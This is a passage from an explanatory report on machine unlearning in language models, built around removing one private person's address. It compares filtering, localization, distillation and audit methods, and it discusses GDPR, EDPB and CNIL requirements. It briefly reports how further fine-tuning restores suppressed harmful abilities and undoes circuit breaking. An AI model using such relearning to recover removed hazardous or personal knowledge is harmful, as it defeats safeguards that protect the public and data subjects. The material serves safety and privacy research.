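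Further training also partly reversed the forgetting. When Sasaki and colleagues trained an unlearned model on 400 ordinary instructions and replies, the success rate of harmful requests rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them. It might suit a medical assistant whose users can see only its answers, but would be a poor choice for a model with public weights. Nobody has tested whether it removes facts about a particular person.

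### Searching the training text

A developer who has the training data can search it for Anna Weber's name. The search could find a page with her former address even if no prompt makes the model output it. But finding relevant text is only part of the problem, as *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reports for songs and books.

The CleanSlate benchmark starts with a request to stop a model from reproducing a work and tests different ways of finding the text to unlearn. Parts of a work can turn up in unexpected places. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. In one training corpus, exact five-word matches from at least 147 documents covered 94.2% of the song. A phrase can also come from a source older than the work. A recent song by The Weeknd overlapped with text from before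 its release because it quotes a poem from 1910.

For each model, Jha and colleagues chose 50 works that the model could partly reproduce. They split each work into overlapping passages of 200 characters and gave the model the first half of each passage. They counted a passage as extractable if the model assigned the exact second half a probability of at least 0.001. They built forget sets by searching for keywords, searching for exact matches, or using the test passages themselves.

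With simplified negative preference optimization, forget sets from text search reduced the number of extractable passages from works requested for removal by only 21 to 22% on average across six models. Extractable passages from other works fell by 23 to 26%. Using the test passages as the forget set reduced the number by 99.4% for the requested works, but also by 86.3% for the others.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the unlearning method. It gives averages for three of the models.

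| Forget set | Unlearning method | Drop in requested passages | Drop in other passages | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Simplified negative preference optimization | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | Representation misdirection | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | Simplified negative preference optimization | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
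| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Test passages | Representation misdirection | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

The same search results led to almost no suppression with one method and almost complete suppression with another, so the weak results in the first row don't show that the search missed the important text. Whenever suppression was strong, the model also lost most of its ability to reproduce other works. The forget sets also differed in size, and larger ones led to more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the text. The 100% figures are circular because they come from testing the model on the same passages it was trained to forget.

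A search for a person may work better than a search for a song, because few unrelated documents contain an unusual full name. It would still miss a page that calls Anna Weber "the tenant at number 12" or misspells her name, and it might return pages about other people with the same name. This approach still requires locating the knowledge, but in the corpus rather than in the model's answers. That helps with facts the model doesn't express, but only for someone who has the corpus.

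### Filtering before training

Filtering removes unwanted documents before the model can learn from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, with and without material related to biological threats. Their fullest pipeline has two stages:

1. A program looks for words from a list of technical terms and keeps every document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of the total.
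2. A small classifier, trained on documents labelled by experts and by a language model, decides which of the remaining documents to remove.

The filtered models did no better than chance on biosecurity questions when they had to score each possible answer separately, and their general abilities did not noticeably decline. O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly, far more than guessing would. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

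The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states on harmful text. These results are what one would expect if the filtered models had nothing to recover and had to learn the material from the new text, much as a reference model would.

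However, filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When given the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Similarly, a model that has never seen Anna Weber's address can repeat it from a web page that a search tool retrieves.

The filter also needs a definition of the topic. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents in the WMDP forget set. The method therefore still depends on an expert-assembled forget set, although the set only has to identify the topic, not cover every fact. If the definition is loose, the filter removes a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, whose own method appears below, the classifier finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

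In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduce this loss by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models to lack medical knowledge but keep biology. They either ignored errors on medical tokens during training or also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. With token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

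Token filtering relies on a classifier trained to recognize medical content, which is only a proxy for the content that teaches a model medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that some text can improve an ability without containing the relevant knowledge. They also note that small amounts of text can be enough, citing the language model GPT-2, which picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

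For a single person, the definition can start from a name, which seems to make it easier, but not every sentence about the person contains the name. In "Anna Weber moved in 2014. Her flat was at Lendplatz 4", the second sentence gives the address without it. A document filter would remove both sentences, while a token filter would have to link "Her" to Weber to remove the address.

### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

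Filters fail when they miss relevant documents. Training-time localization is meant to tolerate such misses by collecting the unwanted knowledge in a small set of weights and then deleting those weights.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Normally, every training example can change all of a model's weights. Gradient routing uses each example's label to limit which weights that example can change. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model so that examples of the word "California" mainly changed the weights feeding one number in its internal states. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", which had received no special treatment. Unlabelled material tends to end up in the same place as related labelled material, an effect the researchers call *absorption*.

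Absorption could make an incomplete list good enough. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested this with a method called Selective Gradient Masking. It sets aside a small group of weights $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ and treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted can change only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$.
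- For text labelled as wanted, the training sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero, so the model learns to do without those weights.
- Unlabelled text can change all the weights.

After training, setting $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero removes the unwanted knowledge.

In the first test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights trained on stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That equals about 0.7% of the unlabelled text, and the share was smaller in larger models. With filtering, by comparison, the model learns from everything the filter misses.

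They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. When they trained it on biology again, it took 350 steps to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. A model treated with representation misdirection took 50 steps. Models trained on strictly and weakly filtered data took 350 and 325, so localization was about as hard to reverse as filtering. Localization also left the model with more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than strict filtering did.

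These models were very small, and the Wikipedia test measured how well they predicted text, not which questions they could answer. The method also needs labels for a good part of the topic before training begins. Absorption probably works because texts in Spanish or about biology have a lot in common. An unlabelled page with Anna Weber's address may change the ordinary weights instead. Setting aside weights for everyone who might later ask for removal is also impractical.

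### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can match a reference model's outputs and still hold the unwanted ability. They started with a model trained on English and Korean text and a reference model trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's output probabilities until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model improved much faster, so traces of Korean must have remained in its weights.

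But a model trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. Training one model on another's outputs, called *distillation*, seems to copy what the original model does without copying abilities it has but doesn't use.

In practice there is no reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted ability and then distilled the unlearned model into a fresh one. The new models were much harder to retrain, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning worked. One experiment aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Representation misdirection left the model with 62% accuracy on the operations it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that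 makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. Distillation also gave weaker protection after representation misdirection.

Training a new model from scratch costs a lot, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Each weight changes according to

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the model stays as it is, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts again from random weights. In the main tests, $\beta$ was only 0.1, so the damage consisted mostly of shrinking the weights. A higher $\alpha$ made the knowledge harder to restore but the repair more expensive.

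The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, a released model. It slowed the return of WMDP knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

Distillation still needs a forget set, because the first step is ordinary unlearning. But it might also remove facts that the set omits. The new model can learn only from what the old one outputs on the text used for distillation. If none of that text concerns Anna Weber, the old model is unlikely to express her address, and the new model may never learn it. By the same reasoning, useful facts that the old model rarely expresses would also disappear. None of the experiments tested individual facts, and small differences in output probabilities could still carry some information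 about them. A direct test would be to plant facts in a model, leave them out of the forget set, and check whether the new model has them after distillation.

### Facts that can be worked out from others

A model that doesn't store Anna Weber's address may still produce it by combining other facts. Suppose the model has stored that she shared a flat with Jonas Huber and that Huber lived at Lendplatz 4. Removing only the pages that give her address would leave both facts, while removing every page that names her would also remove the fact that they shared a flat. A stricter standard, *deep unlearning*, therefore requires that nobody can deduce the removed fact from those that remain in the model.

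If the model deduces the address from other facts it knows about Huber, it may no longer store the address itself. Someone then has to find those facts and remove one of them.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* covers six kinds of reasoning, including following a chain of facts, ruling out alternatives and working backwards from a false consequence. For each kind, it measures the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed:

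$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

One method takes the changes that training on the unwanted material would make to the weights and subtracts them. On Llama 3.1 8B, this removed 59.0% of the accuracy on direct questions and 63.5% on chains, but only 27.6% on questions that required working backwards. An audit limited to direct questions and chains would have missed much of what remained.

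A large drop in accuracy can also overstate how much knowledge was removed. Representation misdirection removed only 22.0% of the same model's accuracy on direct questions, but 81.3% on questions that involved ruling out alternatives. The model could still state most of the facts, so it probably failed the harder questions because its reasoning was damaged. Multi-step questions are therefore useful for detecting knowledge that survives, but failing them is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

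Other work looks for the supporting facts or tries to block the final answer. *GONE* (2026) uses a graph of facts to build chains of two and three steps around each target. It takes the facts to keep from unrelated parts of the graph, so they are less likely to preserve a chain leading back to the target. *Breaking Chains* (2024) splits a complex question into simpler ones and uses the unlearned model's uncertainty about the intermediate answers to decide whether the question touches on forgotten material. The original model supplies those answers, so the method requires keeping a copy that still holds the facts. Both approaches start from a known target and can't find connections to an address that nobody has listed.

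Filtering has the same problem with whole subjects. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model trained without biology articles predicted biology text better if its training data still included articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Some of the improvement may come from biology passages in those articles, and some from what the subjects have in common. Either way, the choice of which articles to remove with a topic affects how much the model can still work out about it.

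### Cost and use on an existing model

The evidence that little knowledge is left to recover is strongest for filtering and localization, but both have to be in place before the model learns the material, and a request like Anna Weber's usually arrives afterwards.

| Method | What someone must still specify | Works on an existing model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive Unlearning | The abilities to keep | Yes | 10,000 training steps and most other abilities |
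| Corpus search | Which text belongs to the target | Yes, with the training data | A searchable corpus, then ordinary unlearning |
| Filtering | The boundaries of the topic | No | Under 1% of training compute for the filter, plus a new model |
| Localization | Labels for much of the topic | No | About 5 to 6% more training compute, plus a new model |
| Distillation | A forget set for the first step | Yes | 60 to 80% of the compute for retraining in the small experiments |

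The figure for distillation is for the setting that matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It saves less than half the compute of retraining, but only 0.01% of the training data needed labels. For a large model, that is still far too much compute for a single request. A company that already plans to distil a smaller model from a larger one could unlearn first with little extra compute.

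An outsider who has only the weights can't search or filter the training corpus. Exclusive Unlearning is practical if the model needs to do just one job and nobody can train it further. Otherwise, the outsider has to build a forget set by prompting the model and test how much the set misses.

The developer can do better by searching the training data for pages that contain Anna Weber's name, her known addresses or the names of people close to her, and adding what the model has learned from those pages to the forget set. It can also remove the pages from the next model's training data. Her address may still be recoverable until that model replaces the current one, and for as long as copies of the old weights circulate.

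## What an audit must show before knowledge is called removed

Until a new model replaces the current one, the developer has to tell Anna Weber what unlearning achieved. "We have removed your data" could have any of the five meanings set out at the start, ranging from "the model no longer states your address" to "nobody can distinguish the model from a reference model". Each meaning needs different evidence, so the developer should say which one it intends.

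### Evidence for each meaning of "removed"

| Meaning | Tests | Access | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not state the fact in reply to an ordinary question | Several wordings in both directions, with many sampled answers to each | The model's answers | The same questions to the original model and about invented people |
| No prompt that the testers tried draws the fact out | Prompts with clues, added context, thinking and other languages | The model's answers and reasoning | The same prompts about invented people, and a check that the model can repeat a fact it has just read |
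| The testers cannot read the fact from internal states | New probes, a lens and activation patching | The weights of the original and unlearned models | A successful result on the original model, random labels for probes, and decoy answers |
| Brief further training does not bring the fact back | Training on other listed facts, on unrelated text and on full answers about other people, plus rounding of the weights | The weights | The same training for the original model and for a reference model or its closest substitute |
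| Nobody can tell the model from a reference model | All of the above, plus membership tests and a comparison of answer probabilities | The training data and enough computing power to retrain | A retrained model that passes the same tests, and a second one to show how much retrained models vary |

An auditor who wants to make a stronger claim should also run the weaker tests earlier in the table, because a well-chosen prompt can still bring out an address that a lens fails to find. No set of tests can fully establish the last meaning in the table. An auditor can say only that the tests they ran found no difference between the two models.

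The right level depends on what access people have to the model. Evidence about prompts may be enough for a service that returns only text, but a developer who releases the weights also needs results from the relearning test. The tests in every row cover only listed facts, so each claim also needs an estimate of how much of the knowledge the list covers.

### Testing the measure on a retrained model

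Testing a retrained model is a way to check the test itself. The model was never trained on the material, so if it fails, something must be wrong with the test. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) reports such a case.

Researchers gave two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, extra training on 1,000 texts and treated 200 of them as a deletion request. Because they controlled the extra training, they could repeat it without those 200 texts to get a reference model for that stage.

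Their *membership test* is a form of the membership inference described earlier. It gives each text $z$ the score

$$s(z) = \frac{L(z)}{L_{\text{base}}(z)},$$

where $L$ is the loss of the model under test and $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of the same model before the extra training. The division allows for some texts being easier to predict than others. A low score suggests that the extra training included the text. They then calculate the AUC, here the chance that a requested text scores higher than a comparison text that was not part of the extra training. At 0.5 the scores don't separate the two groups at all, and evaluators often take a value near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting.

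That conclusion holds only if the comparison texts score the way the requested texts would after a genuine deletion. Gulati and Wunder therefore run the test on the retrained model first, and accept the test only if the average AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55. They call the whole procedure a *reference-gated audit*.

| AUC for the retrained model | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 0.474 | 0.473 |
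| Excerpts from books | 0.122 | 0.257 |

The test worked on the abstracts but failed on the books. A value of 0.257 means that in about three-quarters of pairs, the requested excerpt looked more familiar than the comparison excerpt, even though the retrained model had seen neither in its extra training. An evaluator who trusted this test would have concluded that a perfect deletion had failed.

The comparison group probably caused the failure. The base model had probably seen the books behind the requested excerpts in its original training, but not the books behind the comparison excerpts. The other 800 training excerpts came from the same pool as the requested ones, so training on them may have made the requested ones easier to predict. When Gulati and Wunder compared the requested excerpts with unused excerpts from the same pool, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this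 only on Qwen and only after seeing the failure, so the result explains one case and doesn't show that the book benchmark is always misleading.

An auditor could make the same mistake with Anna Weber by comparing old web pages about her with pages written after the model's training ended. The two groups differ in date and style, and the test might detect those differences instead of membership in the training data. Pages about similar people from the same sites and years would make a better comparison if the model never trained on them, but an outsider without the training data can't be sure of that.

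### Why no tested method passed

A membership score near 0.5 is not enough on its own, because a badly damaged model may find every text equally unfamiliar. Gulati and Wunder therefore require an unlearned model to meet three conditions at once:

- Its membership AUC lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The change is targeted. The loss on the requested texts rises by at least half as much as it would under retraining, and the loss on the retained texts changes by no more than a fifth of that amount.
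- Perplexity on retained and unseen texts rises by no more than 10%.

To measure the targeted change on a group of texts $P$, they calculate

$$\text{TSF}(P) = \frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P) - L_{\text{start}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(D_f) - L_{\text{start}}(D_f)},$$

where $D_f$ is the set of requested texts and "start" is the model before unlearning. Suppose the loss on the requested texts is 2.0 at the start, 2.4 after retraining and 2.3 after unlearning. The result is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If unlearning also raises the loss on the retained texts from 2.00 to 2.05, the result for those is 0.125, and the model meets the second condition.

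Two controls measure how much the loss changes when nobody deletes anything. Repeating the original training with different random choices changed the loss on the abstracts by 0.001. Training the model on 200 new texts, as a company might in a routine update, changed it by 0.132. Without the second control, an evaluator could attribute to the unlearning method a change that a routine update would also produce.

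Gulati and Wunder used the abstracts to test SCRUB, gradient ascent, and negative preference optimization on Llama, combining the last two with training on the retained texts. SCRUB trains a model to match its earlier version on the retained texts and to differ from it on the ones requested for removal. No setting of any method met all three conditions. Weak gradient ascent changed the model too little, and strong gradient ascent badly damaged it. At four of the seven strengths in one series, the average membership AUC was in the accepted range, but perplexity on the retained texts rose by a factor of at least 12.7.

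On the book excerpts, a strong version of gradient ascent reached an AUC of 0.501 with the better comparison group, closer to 0.5 than the retrained model's 0.523. But the model collapsed in two of three runs and lost too much ability in all of them.

Averages can also hide failures. At one setting, the average over three runs met the conditions for targeted change and preserved ability, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. The specific model a developer releases therefore has to pass on its own.

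The conditions can be met, since the retrained Llama model passed them in all three runs. The results don't show that these methods always fail, because the thresholds are practical choices, the models are small, and each method ran for at most 100 updates.

They also concern a narrower task than Anna Weber's request. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish *untraining*, which removes the influence of particular training examples, from removing a broader concept. The reference-gated audit tests untraining, using a complete list of those examples. An outsider could adapt it by training a copy of the model on documents about invented people, using the chosen method to remove one of those people, and checking whether the result passes. That would test the measure and the method before anyone applied them to Weber, though facts from a model's main training may be harder to remove.

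### What an incomplete list does to the result

Even a careful test of the listed facts can give a badly wrong picture of the whole. Let $c$ be the coverage of the forget set, $\ell$ the share of listed facts that the model still reveals under the strongest test, and $m$ the same share for omitted facts. The share of all the knowledge that remains is

$$R = c\,\ell + (1-c)\,m.$$

Suppose a model originally held 100 facts and the forget set lists 38 of them, a coverage of 0.38, which is close to what CONFS achieved on TOFU. Suppose also that listed facts leak 2% of the time and omitted facts 90% of the time, which are invented rates. Fewer than one of the listed facts still leaks, but about 56 of the 62 omitted facts do. So 57% of the knowledge remains, while a report based only on the forget set would put it at 2%.

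| Coverage | Leak rate in the report | Knowledge that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 2% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 2% | 37% |
| 0.77 | 2% | 22% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 3% |

At a coverage of 0.38, a better unlearning method would hardly help, because 56% of the knowledge would remain even if no listed fact leaked. With the original leak rates, coverage would have to reach about 0.97 to bring the remaining knowledge below 5%.

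The result depends heavily on $m$, which an auditor can estimate from the trial run with omitted facts. For a subject such as biosecurity, where a small sample can suppress the whole field, $m$ may be low when measured with ordinary questions and much higher when measured after retraining. The auditor should therefore measure $\ell$ and $m$ with the same test.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose an auditor tests 100 facts and none of them leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each fact leaks with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level:

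$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100 facts the limit is about 3%, and for 300 facts about 1%.

The limit applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If the 300 facts are a random sample from a large forget set, the auditor can conclude that at most about 1% of the facts in that set leak under this test. The test doesn't measure leakage of facts omitted from the set. At a coverage of 0.38, the omitted facts make up 62% of the total, and the model could still know all of them.

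The auditor also has to count facts rather than questions. Asking 20 questions about each of 15 facts does not give 300 independent trials of whether facts leak. If the audit finds no leaks among 15 randomly sampled facts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all the facts that leak is about 18%.

If Anna Weber's address appears in none of 200 sampled answers to the same question, the chance that the next answer contains it is at most about 1.5%. Someone who asked that question 100 times could still have up to a 78% chance of getting the address.

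### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company processed the data unlawfully. As Gulati and Wunder point out, the article doesn't specify how to test a trained model for data that remains after erasure.

The most detailed standard comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when a model counts as anonymous and therefore falls outside the GDPR. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is "insignificant" for every person whose data was used to train it. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer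 or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the available technology.

Under the opinion, authorities should consider direct access to the model as well as queries, and may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. They should treat a successful test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. The developer's records should ideally show who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from the records that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

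Anonymity and erasure are separate questions. An audit of Anna Weber's details can't show that a model is anonymous, because the model may reveal someone else's data. A developer might still meet her erasure request even if the model contains other people's data.

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, applies the right to erasure to any model that is not anonymous, which generally includes large language models. When someone makes such a request, the CNIL recommends that developers query the model with carefully selected prompts to see whether it has retained data about the person. Developers may also ask the person for prompts that reveal the data. The test is still circular, because both sides may miss the prompt that brings out the former address. If the developer can't rule out memorization, the CNIL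 recommends telling the person so.

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy, and allows companies to combine several requests in one round. The deadline is normally one month and can be extended by two. If retraining would be disproportionate, developers can filter the system's outputs instead, provided they show that the filter is effective and hard to get around. Proportionality depends on how sensitive the data is and what the remedy would cost. In one CNIL example, a company may in principle refuse a public figure's request to retrain a large model that correctly describes their public functions. In another, a company must in principle offer a solution when its insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim. Anna Weber's former address is closer to the insurance case.

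The EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. It acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. If a system outputs sensitive data such as health information, the EDPB expects the company to block it immediately, for example with stronger filters, and to consider unlearning in the longer term. It accepts unlearning as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if an algorithm can guarantee the deletion of specific data. None of the methods in the experiments above offers such a guarantee.

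The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) draw on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. This depends on whether the holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. An auditor should therefore specify who might try to make the identification. A stranger may be unable to connect "the tenant at Lendplatz 4" with Anna Weber, while a former employer could do so at once.

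Companies already struggle to erase data from ordinary records. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on responses that 32 authorities gathered from 764 organisations. The law firm Reed Smith concludes in its summary, *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, that most were doing just enough to get by. Models add another problem, because other companies already run copies of them. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examines correction and erasure when several companies share a model's supply chain.

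### The distance between unlearning and legal aims

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that much confusion comes from treating two aims as one: removing the influence of particular training data, and stopping a model from producing particular content. Achieving either doesn't guarantee the other.

If a law requires the removal of training data, suppressing it with a filter or a trained refusal would probably not be enough. But even a model retrained without someone's phone number might still generate it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also describe a model that has never seen a certain person's health records but was trained on data about similar people. A user who supplies the person's age and address may get a correct guess about their health.

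Retraining remains the best reference for a technical audit, but the second problem weakens it as a legal standard. Someone also has to decide what to leave out before retraining. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing the character Spider-Man means leaving out photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing knowledge of Anna Weber raises the same question about a page on her former flatmate that gives their shared address.

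They doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and suggest that judges and policymakers set reasonable expectations for imperfect best efforts. When they wrote, how Article 17 applies to trained models was still unsettled. The CNIL's guidance has since made this clearer in France, but it leaves open how much testing is enough. Their distinction between the two aims is still useful in an audit, because a developer can state separately what it did to the training data, the weights and the outputs.

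### Access for outside auditors

Gulati and Wunder describe three levels of access, each of which includes the one before. At the lowest level, an auditor has only the released model's outputs or losses. At the second, the auditor also has the model from before unlearning, and at the third, the auditor can examine the weights and gradients of both models. An ordinary customer of a closed service is at the lowest level and often sees only text.

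Outsiders can test much more when the weights are public. If the original model is still available for download, they can run every test in the first four rows of the table, although without the training data they have to use a substitute for the reference model. For a closed model, they depend on the company to provide more than the model's answers.

Data-protection authorities have stronger powers under Article 58 of the GDPR, which allows them to demand access to equipment and to the personal data and other information they need for their work. Anna Weber gets much less access. Under the CNIL's guidance, if she requests a copy of her data, the developer should give her the results of its search in an understandable form, including examples of outputs that contain her data. She can't tell whether the developer searched in the right places, which is a good reason for it to disclose its prompts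 and coverage estimate too.

Access to the models from before and after deletion also creates a privacy risk, because comparing them can reveal whose data the developer deleted. Gulati and Wunder compared the loss on each text before and after exact retraining. The change in loss separated deleted texts from retained ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99 for the two best detectors.

When deletions are rare, many of a detector's flags may be false alarms. Suppose it catches 98% of deleted texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With one deleted text for every 100 others, it flags about one deleted text and one other, so only about half of its flags are correct. Gulati and Wunder project a precision of 37 to 79% for their best detectors at this ratio. That could still be enough to expose Anna Weber if someone already suspects she made a request. An auditor who needs both models should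 work under a duty of confidentiality.

### Whether proof is too much to ask

A developer could reasonably object that nobody can prove a fact is gone, because another prompt, another probe or a longer round of training might still recover it. If the law demanded complete proof, the only safe response to a removal request would be to delete the model, which Bogen and colleagues call an extreme reading of Article 17.

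An audit can't prove that knowledge has been removed, but it can support a more limited claim. The EDPB's test refers to means that people are reasonably likely to use, so it doesn't require a model to resist every conceivable attack. Auditors can also match their effort to the risk. For example, Anna Weber's former address matters more if she is hiding from a violent partner than if it appears on her public website.

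The developer might also restrict access instead of changing the model, by keeping the weights private, limiting the number of queries and filtering the outputs. A filter that blocks the home addresses of all private people would also block an address that nobody listed, which unlearning can't do. The CNIL recommends general rules of this kind over a list of people who have made requests, because the list itself needs protection and may make it easier to work out who is on it. Goel and colleagues propose a related safeguard, in which a risk score from the model's internal states helps decide when the system should decline to answer.

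For a closed service, this may protect Anna Weber better than unlearning alone. But a filter can miss a hint, such as a tram stop near her flat, and it offers no protection if the weights leak. For this reason, the EDPB tells authorities to consider unintended disclosure. Filters hardly help with public weights, since anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Because the data stays in the model, a developer that relies on restrictions should say it has blocked the information, not removed it.

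### A sample claim

The following statement shows what an honest claim about a model with public weights could look like. All the figures are invented.

> This statement covers version 2.1 of the model and 130 facts about Anna Weber that version 2.0 held. No prompt the testers tried drew these facts out of version 2.1, but the developer does not claim that they are gone from the weights. The developer first found 120 facts by prompting version 2.0 in German and English, with thinking turned on, and by prompting a copy trained to answer fully. It then checked the list against details from Ms Weber's own papers, which the prompt writers had not seen. Version 2.0 held 25 of those details and the list contained 15 of them, so coverage was about 60%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 77%. The developer added the ten missing details before unlearning. Testers then asked about each fact in eight ways,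 including reversed questions, and sampled 200 answers to each question. None of the facts appeared more often than in answers about invented people. Ms Weber's former address never appeared, though the chance of it appearing in an answer to any one question could still be up to about 1.5%. The developer also trained copies of version 2.1 on four-fifths of the facts at a time, for up to 1,000 steps at six learning rates, and asked about the rest. The copies gave 9 of the 130 facts, compared with 4 when the training facts concerned an invented person. Longer or different training might bring back more. If the coverage estimate holds for everything version 2.0 held about Ms Weber, about 70 facts remain unlisted, with a range of 26 to 163, and unlearning has probably left most of them in place. Copies of version 2.0 are still in circulation and contain all the facts.

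The estimate of 70 is the original 120 facts divided by 0.60, which gives 200, minus the 130 that the developer eventually listed. The estimate is too low if her papers contain mostly prominent facts.

The developer is right to claim only that the prompts failed. The difference between nine recovered facts and four could be chance, or it could mean that traces remain in the weights. Weber can act on this information by searching her old documents for more details to add, asking companies that run version 2.0 to replace it, or complaining to the authority if the remaining risk is too high. The statement should also be dated, because the EDPB counts new technology among the means that people may use, and a better extraction method would make the tests out of date.
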